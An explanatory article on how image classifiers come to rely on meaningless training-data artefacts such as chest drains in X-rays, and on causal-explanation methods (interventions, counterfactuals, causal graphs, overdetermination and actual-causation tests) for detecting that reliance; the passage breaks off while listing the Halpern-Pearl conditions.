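# Detecting meaningless artefacts in training data through causal explanation

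## What is a meaningless artefact, and how does a model come to rely on one?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several categories. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into "effusion" (fluid around the lung) and "no effusion". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers collect training data, which are inputs labelled with their correct categories, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels. The developers therefore don't write the diagnostic rule themselves. When the trained network is given a new image, it returns a probability, such as 0.97 for effusion, and its users treat any probability above a chosen threshold (often 0.5) as a yes.

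A feature is any property of the input that could affect the output, such as a shadow at the base of the lung, the brightness of the film or a plastic tube. Doctors treat effusion by draining the fluid through a tube, so X-rays of patients with effusion often show one. A classifier can score well by detecting the tube but miss patients who have not been treated yet. The tube is an artefact, a feature that is correlated with the label in the training data but not in the task the model is meant to learn. The fluid shadow is a meaningful feature because it is related to the label in the task itself. Researchers also use the terms "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "bias", and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) notes that this variety of terms makes related work hard to find.

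A toy classifier with two features makes the problem concrete. Let F be 1 if the image shows a fluid shadow and 0 if it does not, and let T be 1 or 0 for a drain tube in the same way. The classifier computes

p(effusion) = sigmoid(−5 + 10F + 10T),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Only four inputs are possible.

| Fluid shadow (F) | Drain tube (T) | −5 + 10F + 10T | p(effusion) |
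|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 | 0.0067 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.9933 |
| 1 | 1 | 15 | 0.9999997 |

The defect is in the third row, where the model gives a near-certain diagnosis of effusion to a patient who still has the tube but whose fluid has already drained.

### Correlation in the data, reliance in the model

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, give a definition that works for any kind of data. Let f(x) be 1 when input x has a given feature and 0 otherwise. Let D be the training distribution, the process that produced the training examples, and let D* be an ideal distribution that represents the task the model should learn. The feature is an artefact if f(x) correlates with the label in D but not in D*. Sampling from D* is usually impractical, so as a proxy they suggest imagining expert annotators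 labelling examples carefully drawn from the setting where the model will be used.

This definition covers the data but not what any particular model does with it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore also ask whether a given model exploits the artefact, and whether it did so for a specific prediction. Counting examples can show whether a feature correlates with the label, but not whether a trained model relies on that feature, meaning that it causally uses the feature to make predictions. This is because two models can fit the same data in different ways.

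Their test on film reviews shows that the measured effect of an artefact can depend heavily on how it is edited. They trained a classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones, then edited 100 test reviews that each contained a numerical rating such as "8/10". Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions. Replacing a rating r with 10 − r flipped 34%, and giving positive reviews a 1 and negative reviews a 10 flipped 38%. The model plainly relies on ratings, but most predictions stayed the same after each edit. Deletion may have had less effect because it only removes evidence, and the remaining prose can still support the original prediction, whereas a reversed rating adds evidence for the opposite one.

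### Why training rewards any predictive cue

Training algorithms minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Training favours any feature that lowers the loss, whatever its relation to the disease.

For an image with label y (1 for effusion, 0 for none), the derivative of the toy classifier's loss is (p − y)F with respect to the weight on F and (p − y)T with respect to the weight on T. Suppose that every training image with fluid also shows a tube, and no image without fluid does. Then F = T, so the two derivatives are identical at every step, and weights that start equal stay equal. The classifier sigmoid(−5 + 20F) would be better because it ignores the tube. But it gives the same probabilities as the toy classifier on these images,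 so its loss is the same and training does not favour it.

In practice, an artefact's correlation with the label is rarely perfect, but models often rely on the artefact even when a more reliable feature is present. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts a distinction between a feature's predictivity, which is its correlation with the label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. A drain tube is easier to pick out than a subtle sign of disease, so a model can come to rely on the tube even if it is less predictive.

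Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built an extreme case in which one feature determined the label completely, so no other feature could add information. A second feature, the artefact, agreed with the label in only 90% of training examples but had values ten times as large. The other 298 inputs were noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples reached 100% accuracy on them, but its accuracy fell below 40%, worse than chance, on new data in which the artefact agreed with the label only 10% of the time. Their explanation is that cross-entropy training moves towards the solution that separates the classes by a fixed margin with the smallest weights. A feature with large values needs only a small weight, and the model can fit the examples where the artefact disagrees with the label by memorising noise.

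LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a similar result for a small neural network in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their task, the label depends on a combination of two inputs, while a third input, the artefact, nearly always matches the label. The network learns the artefact first, exponentially fast, and this suppresses learning of the real signal. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 1 where the artefact agrees with the label and to 0 where it disagrees. The proof requires disagreeing examples to become vanishingly rare. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when these examples make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the signal too but retains the artefact, with separate subnetworks for each.

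Collecting more data can stop a model from relying on one artefact, but still more data can make it rely on another. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule, plus some excess bits for every example that the rule predicts imperfectly. With few examples, stating the rule takes up most of the length, so a crude artefact gives the shortest description. As examples are added, a complex and accurate rule eventually saves more bits on predictions than it takes to state. More data therefore favours the meaningful feature, unless a still more complex cue, specific to the sources of the data, predicts the labels even better. In that case the model is robust only in a middle range of dataset sizes, and with more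 data it comes to rely on the source-specific cue. In the paper's experiments on coloured digits with hidden watermarks, neural networks switched between features in the predicted order as the dataset grew.

### Why an ordinary test set hides the problem

Developers normally hold back a random part of their data and measure accuracy on it. This catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on an artefact, because the held-back part contains the same artefact in the same proportions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with that layout but dropped to random guessing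 once the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separated the two classes, so no test on similar images could have revealed which one the network used.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, measured the effect on real X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using images from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were positive, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. Another network could identify the source of an NIH image 99.95% of the time, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly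 chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

They then assembled training groups that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospital systems. When prevalence was 5% at each, the model's AUC was 0.739 on the usual test, which used held-back images from the same sources, and 0.732 on images from a third system in Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the usual test but fell to 0.641 on the Indiana images. Indiana had only 39 positive cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the results for all four unbalanced groups moved in the same direction.

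### Chest drains in X-ray data

The best-known medical example concerns pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air between the lung and the chest wall, which doctors treat with a drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the 112,120 chest X-rays of the public NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was present. Drains were present in 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign.

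Newer models still have this problem. Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, had an AI coding agent build a pneumothorax classifier from the same collection. A clinician recognised drains as a likely shortcut and asked for less dependence on them. The agent trained a drain detector to supply the missing drain labels, then rebalanced the data and penalised the classifier for encoding drains. The partial correlation that Zhao and colleagues use to measure shortcut reliance fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false positives that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, where 16% would be expected if drains played no role. On drain-free images from a hospital in Nagoya, the AUC rose from 0.701 to 0.898. Nobody checked the detector's labels by hand, but performance on drain-free images improved in all five test collections.

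However, gaps between subgroups are indirect evidence, because patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways that also affect the image, and the drain labels may be wrong. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, found a much smaller gap in a newer medical model, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They also inspected five images and found drains in three that were labelled "no drain". Such labelling errors make a small gap hard to interpret.

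### What "meaningless" can and cannot mean

A meaningless artefact can be highly informative. Knowing the hospital helped to predict pneumonia in the combined data, and a chest drain is good evidence that a patient has had a pneumothorax. "Meaningless" describes the feature's relation to the task, which someone has to define. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a spurious signal as one that encodes the label but has "no meaningful connection" to the process that generates the data for the task. They add that only domain expertise can settle whether a signal fits this definition. Geirhos and colleagues say more bluntly that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

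Whether a chest drain is an artefact depends on this choice. Drains follow pneumothorax at any hospital that treats it, so testing a model at a second hospital may not reveal that it relies on them. If the model screens patients who have just arrived, hardly any of them will have a drain, so the correlation disappears in D* and the drain is an artefact. If the model searches an archive for patients who once had a collapsed lung, the drain is among the best features available. Similarly, film ratings are artefacts only if the task is to judge sentiment from prose. Investigating a model can therefore establish that it relies on a feature, but people who know the task must decide whether that feature is an artefact.

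### Causes of a prediction

An intervention tests for reliance by setting a feature to a chosen value while everything else stays fixed. For an image with a tube and no fluid, the toy classifier gives a probability of 0.9933. Removing the tube by setting T to 0 lowers the probability to 0.0067. The statement "without the tube, the classifier would have returned 0.0067" is a counterfactual, and researchers also use that word for the altered image. Comparing patients with and without drains is a weaker test because the two groups also differ in other ways.

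A feature is a necessary cause of a prediction if, all else being equal, the prediction would not have occurred without it. A feature, or a set of features, is a sufficient cause if it produces the prediction when the other candidate causes are absent. In the image with only a tube, the tube is both necessary and sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues use a score that in effect tests for sufficiency. They take images that lack the suspect signal and that the model assigns to some other class, add the signal, and count how often the prediction switches to the class associated with it. They treat a model as reliant on the signal if this happens more than 85% of the time and as normal if it happens less than 10%. The toy classifier would score 100% for the tube.

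A feature can be sufficient for a diagnosis without being necessary. When an image shows both fluid and a tube, erasing the tube lowers the probability of the diagnosis only from 0.9999997 to 0.9933, because the fluid shadow is also enough to produce the diagnosis on its own.

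## What must an explanation show before it counts as causal?

In a hospital, effusion causes a drain tube to be present, because doctors insert one to remove the fluid. In the toy classifier, the tube causes the diagnosis of effusion. These statements don't conflict, because the first is about patients and the second is about a program that turns images into probabilities.

Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, separates the two questions and asks only which inputs caused the program to return one output instead of another. *FADO* (2026) makes the same distinction in different terms. "Predictive attribution" identifies the features a model uses, and "causal attribution" identifies those a person should change to affect the real outcome. An artefact search concerns the features the model uses, even though *FADO* applies the word "causal" only to the world.

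The fluid shadow and the tube on the film are both effects of effusion, and neither causes it, yet the shadow is a meaningful feature. An artefact therefore can't be defined as a feature that causes the prediction but not the disease. Reasoning from the model back to the world is also risky. *Causal scientific explanations from machine learning* warns that causal graphs extracted from predictive models will often miss confounders, which are common causes that make two variables correlate when neither affects the other.

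### Woodward's definition

Philosophers who write about explaining machine-learning models often start from James Woodward's 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. In Woodward's definition, a variable X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while all other variables in the set stay fixed at some value.

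White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, list Woodward's conditions for an intervention on X that tests whether X causes Y. The intervention alone must determine X, overriding X's usual causes. It must affect Y only through X, and it must not change how Y depends on its other causes. Erasing a tube from an X-ray meets these conditions if nothing else in the image changes. If the edit leaves a grey smear, the smear might alter the model's output, so the test no longer isolates the tube's effect.

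Neural networks suit this definition well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) describes a small network as a chain of functions from the input through two hidden layers to the output. The network has no internal randomness, so the same input and intervention always produce the same result. An investigator can therefore run the same image twice and change only one thing, which is impossible with a patient.

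The tube counts as a direct cause of the toy classifier's diagnosis because of the words "at some value". It determines the diagnosis when the image shows no fluid, even though it has little effect when the image shows fluid.

Woodward requires an explanation to state a general relation between X and Y and the actual value of X, not just name a cause. The relation must be at least approximately true, give the actual output for the actual input, and correctly predict a different output under at least one intervention. The formula sigmoid(−5 + 10F + 10T) qualifies because it gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. It also shows that the classifier weights the tube and the fluid equally.

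### Why altered inputs explain little on their own

Many explanation tools don't identify such a relation. They search for a small change to the input that would alter the model's decision, and present the changed input as the explanation. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed these "counterfactual instances" mainly for people affected by automated decisions.

In White and Garcez's example, a bank's model rejects a loan application from Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate with an income of $32,000. A counterfactual instance might show that the model would accept him if his income were $35,000. This is true and may be useful to Mr Jones, but very different models could produce the same instance. One might ignore income until it reaches $35,000. Another might also accept an applicant with an income of $34,000 who enrols on an MBA. The instance doesn't distinguish between these models, or show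 the relative importance of the causes, the form of each cause's effect or how the causes interact. White and Garcez remark that physicists would hardly accept a list of altered cases in place of the governing equation. They conclude that an explanation needs both a causal equation and counterfactual instances that the equation supports.

The CLEAR method fits a regression equation to a model's outputs on many altered versions of one input, then compares the equation with the model. In one example, a neural network gave a person a 0.26 probability of earning more than $50,000. Changing that person's status to married raised the network's output to 0.57, while the equation predicted 0.61, a fidelity error of 0.04. This check is valuable because a counterfactual instance alone contains no prediction that could be wrong. CLEAR Image extends the method to pictures.

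An equation can only cover features that vary among the altered inputs. If none of the alterations to the X-rays adds or removes a tube, the regression cannot estimate the tube's effect. The equation could then match the model on every image tested and still omit the artefact.

### Baron's two standards

Baron distinguishes two guarantees that an explanation method might offer. "Basic causal certification" guarantees that whatever the method reports is causal. "Complete causal certification" guarantees that it reports all the causes. Baron then asks which of these guarantees a search for the closest counterfactuals can provide.

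A counterfactual search can identify causes of a model's decision. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant called Sara, and the search finds three changes that would each reverse the decision: $4,000 more income, $4,000 more savings, or being six years younger. Each change alters one feature and flips the output while the other features stay fixed, so each feature satisfies Woodward's definition of a cause. Often no single change is enough, and the search has to alter several features at once. Baron treats such a group as one variable. Changing it flips the output while everything outside the group stays fixed, so the group is a cause and its members are parts of a cause.

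Grouping changes can let an irrelevant feature count as part of a cause. The toy classifier ignores the brightness of the film, but changing brightness and the tube together can flip its output, so brightness would count as part of a cause under Baron's definition. Requiring the closest counterfactual rules this out if every change adds to the distance, because undoing the brightness change would give a closer counterfactual that still flips the output.

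But favouring close counterfactuals also makes the search fail the second standard. If a small change to one feature flips the output and a large change to another does too, both features are causes, yet the search returns only the closer counterfactual. Baron imagines an applicant called Alex who suspects that a loan model used his race. A dishonest bank could choose a distance measure that always places a change of race further away than a change of income, savings or debt. It could then give Alex only true counterfactuals without ever mentioning race. An honest bank could also leave out race by restricting the search to changes the applicant could feasibly make.

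The same thing can happen with X-rays. The toy classifier classifies an image with neither fluid nor a tube as negative, and adding either a fluid shadow or a tube would flip the decision. If the distance measure treats the shadow as the smaller edit, the search returns only the shadow. A radiologist might then wrongly conclude that the model bases its decisions on the lungs.

An artefact search therefore needs the second guarantee. One true counterfactual may be enough for a loan applicant, but a developer who wants to rule out reliance on drains needs to know that drains are not a cause. A true report about fluid is no evidence of that.

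Finding every cause takes a lot of computation. Baron proposes testing every feature and every group of features, then giving users a searchable list of the causes, alongside the usual counterfactuals for practical advice. Baron leaves open whether this is feasible. Six features form 63 possible groups, but an image divided into 50 segments has more than 10^15, and each group can take many alternative values.

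Testing features in groups matters most when a prediction has more than one sufficient cause. Baron holds the other variables at their actual values, which is narrower than Woodward's "some value". In an image with both fluid and a tube, removing either one leaves the diagnosis positive, so under Baron's test only removing both together reveals a cause. Philosophers study such cases as part of actual causation, the question of what caused a particular event.

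### A newer version of the two standards

In *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025) state similar requirements for attribution scores. "Causal admissibility" means that a feature gets a score of zero if, given what was observed, it could not have affected the outcome. "Explanatory power" means that a feature gets a non-zero score if at least one admissible method would give it one. They also prove that the effects of groups of features cannot be left out in general, because for any group, two systems with different causal histories can differ only in the effect of changing that group.

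Lee and colleagues' method builds on Shapley values, which divide an outcome among features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which the features could be introduced. The "counterfactual" version applies this averaging to the effects of interventions on the observed case. They prove that this version is admissible and satisfies a weaker form of explanatory power, which permits exceptions in a set of causal models with probability zero.

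Gao and Zhao (2025), in *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*, argue that most existing explanation tools measure association instead of causation. They tested their counterfactual measure on coloured digits, where hue was strongly correlated with the digit. They trained one classifier on the colour images and another on greyscale copies, so only the first could rely on hue. Shapley values based on observed correlations were identical for the two classifiers. Shapley values based on interventions did distinguish the classifiers, but they also gave hue a non-zero score on images of the digit 0, which were pure white in this dataset and so had no hue to change. The counterfactual measure distinguished the classifiers too, and its bounds on hue's score for those white images included zero.

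That last result is weaker than a score of exactly zero, because bounds that include zero also allow a small effect. Still, the experiment shows that a popular kind of score can fail to distinguish a classifier that relies on an artefact from one that cannot.

### Learning a causal graph from predictions

The most direct test is to edit the input. In a 2019 study of skin cancer detection, Winkler and colleagues compared the same photographs with and without violet markings and found that the markings significantly affected whether a commercial network classified a lesion as cancerous. Often, though, an auditor has only annotated images and the model's predictions for them. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) proposes a method for this situation.

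Causal explanations use features that people can name, such as effusion or the shape of a bird's wing, because changing a single pixel rarely affects the network's prediction. Confounding makes it hard to tell which of these features the network uses. For example, a disease may produce two visible signs, and both will correlate with the prediction even if the network uses only one. Statistical adjustment for the recorded features may not fix this, because the annotators may not have recorded the feature the network uses.

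The method starts from a table listing each image's features and the model's prediction. An algorithm called FCI draws a graph that links every pair of variables, then deletes a link whenever a statistical test finds the pair independent, either outright or with other variables held constant. It infers the direction of the remaining links from the pattern of dependence where it can. Sani and colleagues add the background knowledge that a prediction cannot cause the content of an image. The resulting graph can contain three kinds of link to the prediction.

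| Link | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| feature → prediction | The feature is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| feature ↔ prediction | The feature is not a cause; an unrecorded common cause produces the correlation |
| feature ∘→ prediction | The feature may be a cause, but the data cannot rule out confounding |

Sani and colleagues first tried this on simulated images of bars, circles and triangles, where they knew the answer. They built a classifier whose output depended only on vertical and horizontal bars, and it was right on 77.89% of 20,000 images. Horizontal bars made triangles more likely, so triangles correlated with the prediction without affecting it. The researchers then left horizontal bars out of the recorded features, as a careless annotator might. FCI correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause and linked triangles to the prediction with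 a double-headed arrow, a sign that the recorded features were incomplete.

In the simulation, circles also made triangles more likely but had no other connection with the classifier. If triangles had influenced the prediction, circles would have correlated with it too. They did not, which implies that triangles had no influence. This inference assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the causal graph makes them so, and never because two effects happen to cancel. The method also assumes that no recorded feature is completely determined by another.

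Sani and colleagues use an example to show why other methods can fail when a feature is missing. The prediction is aZ₁Z₃ + bZ₁ + cZ₂, but Z₃ was not recorded. When Z₁ equals its average, a causal version of the Shapley value that adjusts only for Z₂ gives Z₁ a score of zero. The correct score is −a/2 times the covariance of Z₁ and Z₃, which is generally not zero.

Sani and colleagues also ran two experiments on real images, repeating the search on random resamples of the data to see which links were stable. The first network sorted birds into nine groups with 86.57% accuracy. Among 26 attributes, the most stable possible causes of its predictions included wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape. The second network learned to detect pneumonia from 120 X-rays with pneumonia and 120 with no reported findings, and reached 74.55% accuracy on 55 test images. Among seven findings taken from radiology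 reports, the stable possible causes were effusion, infiltration and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung). They call this reassuring because all three are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

The pneumonia example is less reassuring because nobody knew what the network actually used. The answer could only be checked for plausibility, and a network that relies on an artefact can pass that check. The comparison images had no findings, so the seven findings could occur only in the pneumonia group, and the choice of images itself tied them to the label. The list also contained no drains, hospital markers or other likely artefacts, so none could appear in the graph as a cause.

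A more basic problem is that an arrow in this graph can represent an indirect effect that runs through something outside the model. Effusion leads doctors to insert drains, so it would be a cause of the prediction even if the network detected only the drain. If nobody recorded drains, the graph could then show an arrow from effusion to the prediction even though the network ignored the fluid. To establish that the network relies on the fluid's shadow, an auditor would have to record drains too, or edit the shadow directly. The graph is most useful for ruling out a specific feature as a cause, or for indicating, with a double-headed arrow, that the list of features is incomplete.

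### Are models the kind of thing that has causes?

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, objects to looking for causes in a model because a trained model approximates a mathematical function, and mathematical facts don't cause one another. A model is also software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification distinct from any computer that runs it. Electrical events in a chip cause other events, but on this view people who ask for an explanation want to understand the function, not the chip. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, likewise rejects the claim that standard accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks just as they do to natural phenomena.

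Most of the practice can continue despite the objection. Buijsman accepts that a model's outputs depend counterfactually on its inputs, and proposes to explain models by that dependence. Buijsman also concludes that changes to a model's inputs meet all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention except the requirement that the relations be causal.

Leaving out causation also leaves out the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because the height causes the length. An equation can be read in either direction, and counterfactual search tools do calculate which input would produce a chosen output. Buijsman restores the direction by arguing that any computer running the model must process the input before it can produce the output. But this argument relies on physical causation to supply the direction, which makes it hard to maintain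 that causation is irrelevant.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) do not discuss Buijsman in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, but their account supplies the best reply. They treat a computation as a less detailed causal model of a physical system. The model is correct if intervening on the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the model. In their example, one variable in a logic circuit records whether the first two inputs are equal, and a pair of hidden units does the same job in a small network. Setting those units has the same effect on the network's translated output as setting the variable has on the circuit's output.

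On this account, "the tube caused the diagnosis" is a statement about a running machine that describes it in terms of tubes and diagnoses instead of voltages. Geiger and colleagues assume that computational explanation is causal, but acknowledge that some philosophers deny this. The assumption is reasonable for an audit because an audit examines a deployed system that takes in a particular image and returns a particular number.

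The dispute affects a test's result only when the machine's outputs differ from the function's. Buijsman says that the abstract model and its implementation will give the same answers if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. If a bug in the image-loading software made every X-ray with a tube come out positive, patients would get the wrong diagnosis even though the function contained no trace of the artefact. Intervening on the deployed system would expose this fault, which analysing the function alone would miss.

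## Why can a prediction stay the same when the artefact behind it is removed?

Two vandals throw rocks at a window. The rocks strike at the same moment, and either one alone would have shattered the glass. The window would still have broken if one vandal had stayed at home. It would be odd to conclude that this vandal's throw played no part, because the same reasoning would rule out the other throw too, leaving the broken window without a cause.

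A prediction can stay the same when an artefact is removed because another feature is enough to produce it. This is overdetermination, in which one effect has two or more causes, each sufficient without the others. In *Overdetermining Causes*, Schaffer (2003) uses the example of two rocks thrown at a window, each of which would have shattered it alone, to ask whether each throw caused the shattering or only the two together did. The same question arises when a classifier responds to either a fluid shadow or a drain tube and an X-ray shows both.

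### The removal test on the toy classifier

A removal test erases a feature from an input and measures the change in the prediction. For the toy classifier, sigmoid(−5 + 10F + 10T), erasing the tube reverses the diagnosis if the image shows no fluid. If the image shows both a tube and a fluid shadow, erasing either one lowers the probability by only 0.0067, but erasing both lowers it from nearly 1 to 0.0067 and reverses the diagnosis.

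Erasing the tube takes 10 off the sum inside the sigmoid in both images. But the sigmoid is almost flat at high values, so going from 15 to 5 barely changes the probability, while going from 5 to −5 crosses the steep part of the curve. An auditor who could read the sum would therefore see the tube's influence here, but reading the sum doesn't work for every classifier. If a classifier computes sigmoid(−5 + 10 × max(F, T)), the sum is 5 whether the image shows fluid, the tube or both, so erasing the tube from an image with fluid changes neither the sum nor the probability.

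Suppose an auditor runs the removal test on 100 X-rays with tubes, 98 of which also show fluid. Ninety-eight diagnoses stay the same, and the average probability falls by 0.026. The classifier is right about every patient with fluid, treated or not, and wrong only about the two whose fluid has drained while the tube is still in place. A hospital that used this classifier to decide when to take drains out would get a false positive for every patient who was ready. Yet the auditor might reasonably conclude from the test and the accuracy figures that the tube hardly matters.

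Schaffer argues, in reply to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, that overdetermination is common when something ties the causes together. Kim had claimed that two rocks could hit a window at once only through conspiracy or chance. But when one big rock breaks a window, its eastern and western halves may each have been enough to break it, and they arrive together because they belong to one rock. Artefacts and meaningful features also tend to appear together, as tubes do with fluid. If a model has learned to use both features, overdetermined images will be common in its test set.

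In *Contrastive counterfactual visual explanations with overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2023) divided a real X-ray into segments and replaced some of them with the matching parts of a synthetic healthy image. Replacing segment 4 or segment 11 alone left the probability of effusion unchanged, but replacing both lowered it to 0.43, which reversed the diagnosis.

That result shows that neither segment was necessary, but not that each was sufficient. Similarly, a roof with ten columns may need only any five of them, so it stays up when one is removed, even though no single column could support it. An auditor needs an insertion test to establish that a feature is sufficient. The test adds the feature to an input that lacks both it and the other features that could produce the same prediction. White and colleagues use a separate criterion for sufficiency, by which 17% of the X-rays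 they studied were overdetermined.

### Preemption, joint causes and additive causes

In preemption, one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it otherwise. Halpern (2015) discusses the standard example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's equally accurate throw would have shattered it a moment later. A diagnostic program would have this structure if it returned "effusion" as soon as it found a tube and examined the lungs only when it found none. For an image with both a tube and fluid, the tube would produce the diagnosis and the fluid would be an unused backup.

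Joint causes are each necessary for the effect, as a struck match and oxygen are for a flame. The classifier sigmoid(−15 + 10F + 10T) has this structure because it gives a positive diagnosis only when both fluid (F) and a tube (T) are present. Additive causes each contribute a fixed amount whatever else is present, as in a model that computes the probability as 0.1 + 0.4F + 0.4T.

The table gives the probability that each model returns for an image with both features, and then after each removal.

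| Structure | Both present | Tube removed | Fluid removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination (the toy classifier) | 0.9999997 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| Preemption (tube checked first) | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 |
| Joint causes | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0000003 |
| Additive causes | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Comparing the effect of removing each feature alone with the effect of removing both can show whether the features are redundant. For additive causes, the two single drops of 0.4 add up to the 0.8 drop from removing both. For joint causes, the single drops add up to almost twice the drop from removing both. The toy classifier's features are redundant because the single drops add up to only 0.013, while removing both lowers the probability by 0.993.

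The same comparison can't separate overdetermination from preemption. The program that checks for a tube first returns the same probabilities as sigmoid(−5 + 10 × max(F, T)) for all four possible images, so an auditor can't tell them apart by editing images. The auditor would have to look at the steps inside the program. If the program is a network, it may also have backup components.

This limitation matters less for an artefact audit than it might seem. Suppose the program checked for fluid first and looked for a tube only if it found none. In an image with both, the tube would not have caused the diagnosis. But the program would still diagnose effusion in every patient with a tube and no fluid.

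### Did the tube cause this diagnosis?

Tubes in general are a cause of the toy classifier's diagnoses by Woodward's definition. Philosophers disagree about actual causation, which here means whether a particular tube caused a particular diagnosis in an image that also shows fluid. For simplicity, let D be 1 if the probability is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For the toy classifier, D = max(F, T).

The simplest answer is counterfactual dependence, an idea that most modern accounts take from the philosopher David Lewis. One event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Lawyers call this the but-for test. Neither the tube nor the fluid passes it alone, because removing either one would have left the diagnosis positive. Together they pass, because removing both would have made the diagnosis negative.

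Some philosophers accept this result and conclude that only the pair is a cause. J. L. Mackie and Lewis both found intuitions about such cases unclear and settled on the pair for theoretical reasons. Their view correctly implies that reversing the diagnosis requires erasing both features. However, the but-for test supports this view only weakly, because it also implies that Suzy's throw did not cause the bottle to shatter, which hardly anyone accepts. When a backup is available, a failed but-for test is therefore poor evidence that something is not a cause.

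Schaffer argues that each overdetermining event is a cause in its own right. One argument is that people can use each event as they use other causes, to predict, explain and assign blame. Anyone who knows that a rock is flying at the window can predict that the window will break, and can cite that rock to explain the breakage. A court would not acquit a vandal just because someone else threw a rock too. Another argument is that an unbroken process runs from each throw to the shattering, whereas Billy's rock never reaches an intact bottle. Schaffer also asks how two throws could break the window together if neither contributed anything by itself.

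These arguments apply well to the toy classifier. The tube alone is enough to predict a positive diagnosis, and it adds 10 to the sum whether or not there is fluid. Schaffer's point about manipulation fits less well. A faster rock would have shattered the window sooner, so each throw still affects how the window breaks, but in the version of the classifier that uses max(F, T), making the tube fainter has no effect while the fluid is present.

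The philosopher D. H. Mellor objected that causes should raise the probability of their effects, and that neither rock does so when the other has already made the shattering certain. Schaffer answers with a case of preemption, in which a weak thrower's attempt stops a strong thrower from trying. The attempt makes the window less likely to break, but if the weak throw does break it, that throw is plainly the cause. A cause therefore doesn't have to raise the probability of its effect.

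Richard Wright, a legal scholar, proposed a test for cases in which the but-for test fails. Under his test, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to Mackie and to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A set containing only the fact that a tube is present is sufficient for a positive diagnosis. The set leaves out the fluid, even though the fluid is in the image. Without the tube, the set would be empty and no longer sufficient, so the tube is a cause. By the same reasoning, the fluid is also a cause. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics now generally accept the test, as do a growing number of courts.

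### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl took a more formal approach. They describe a situation with variables and with structural equations, such as D = max(F, T), that determine some variables from others. An actual cause must meet three conditions:

- The cause and the effect both occurred.
- The effect depends on the cause under some permitted setting of the other variables.
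- No smaller part of the cause would meet the other conditions.

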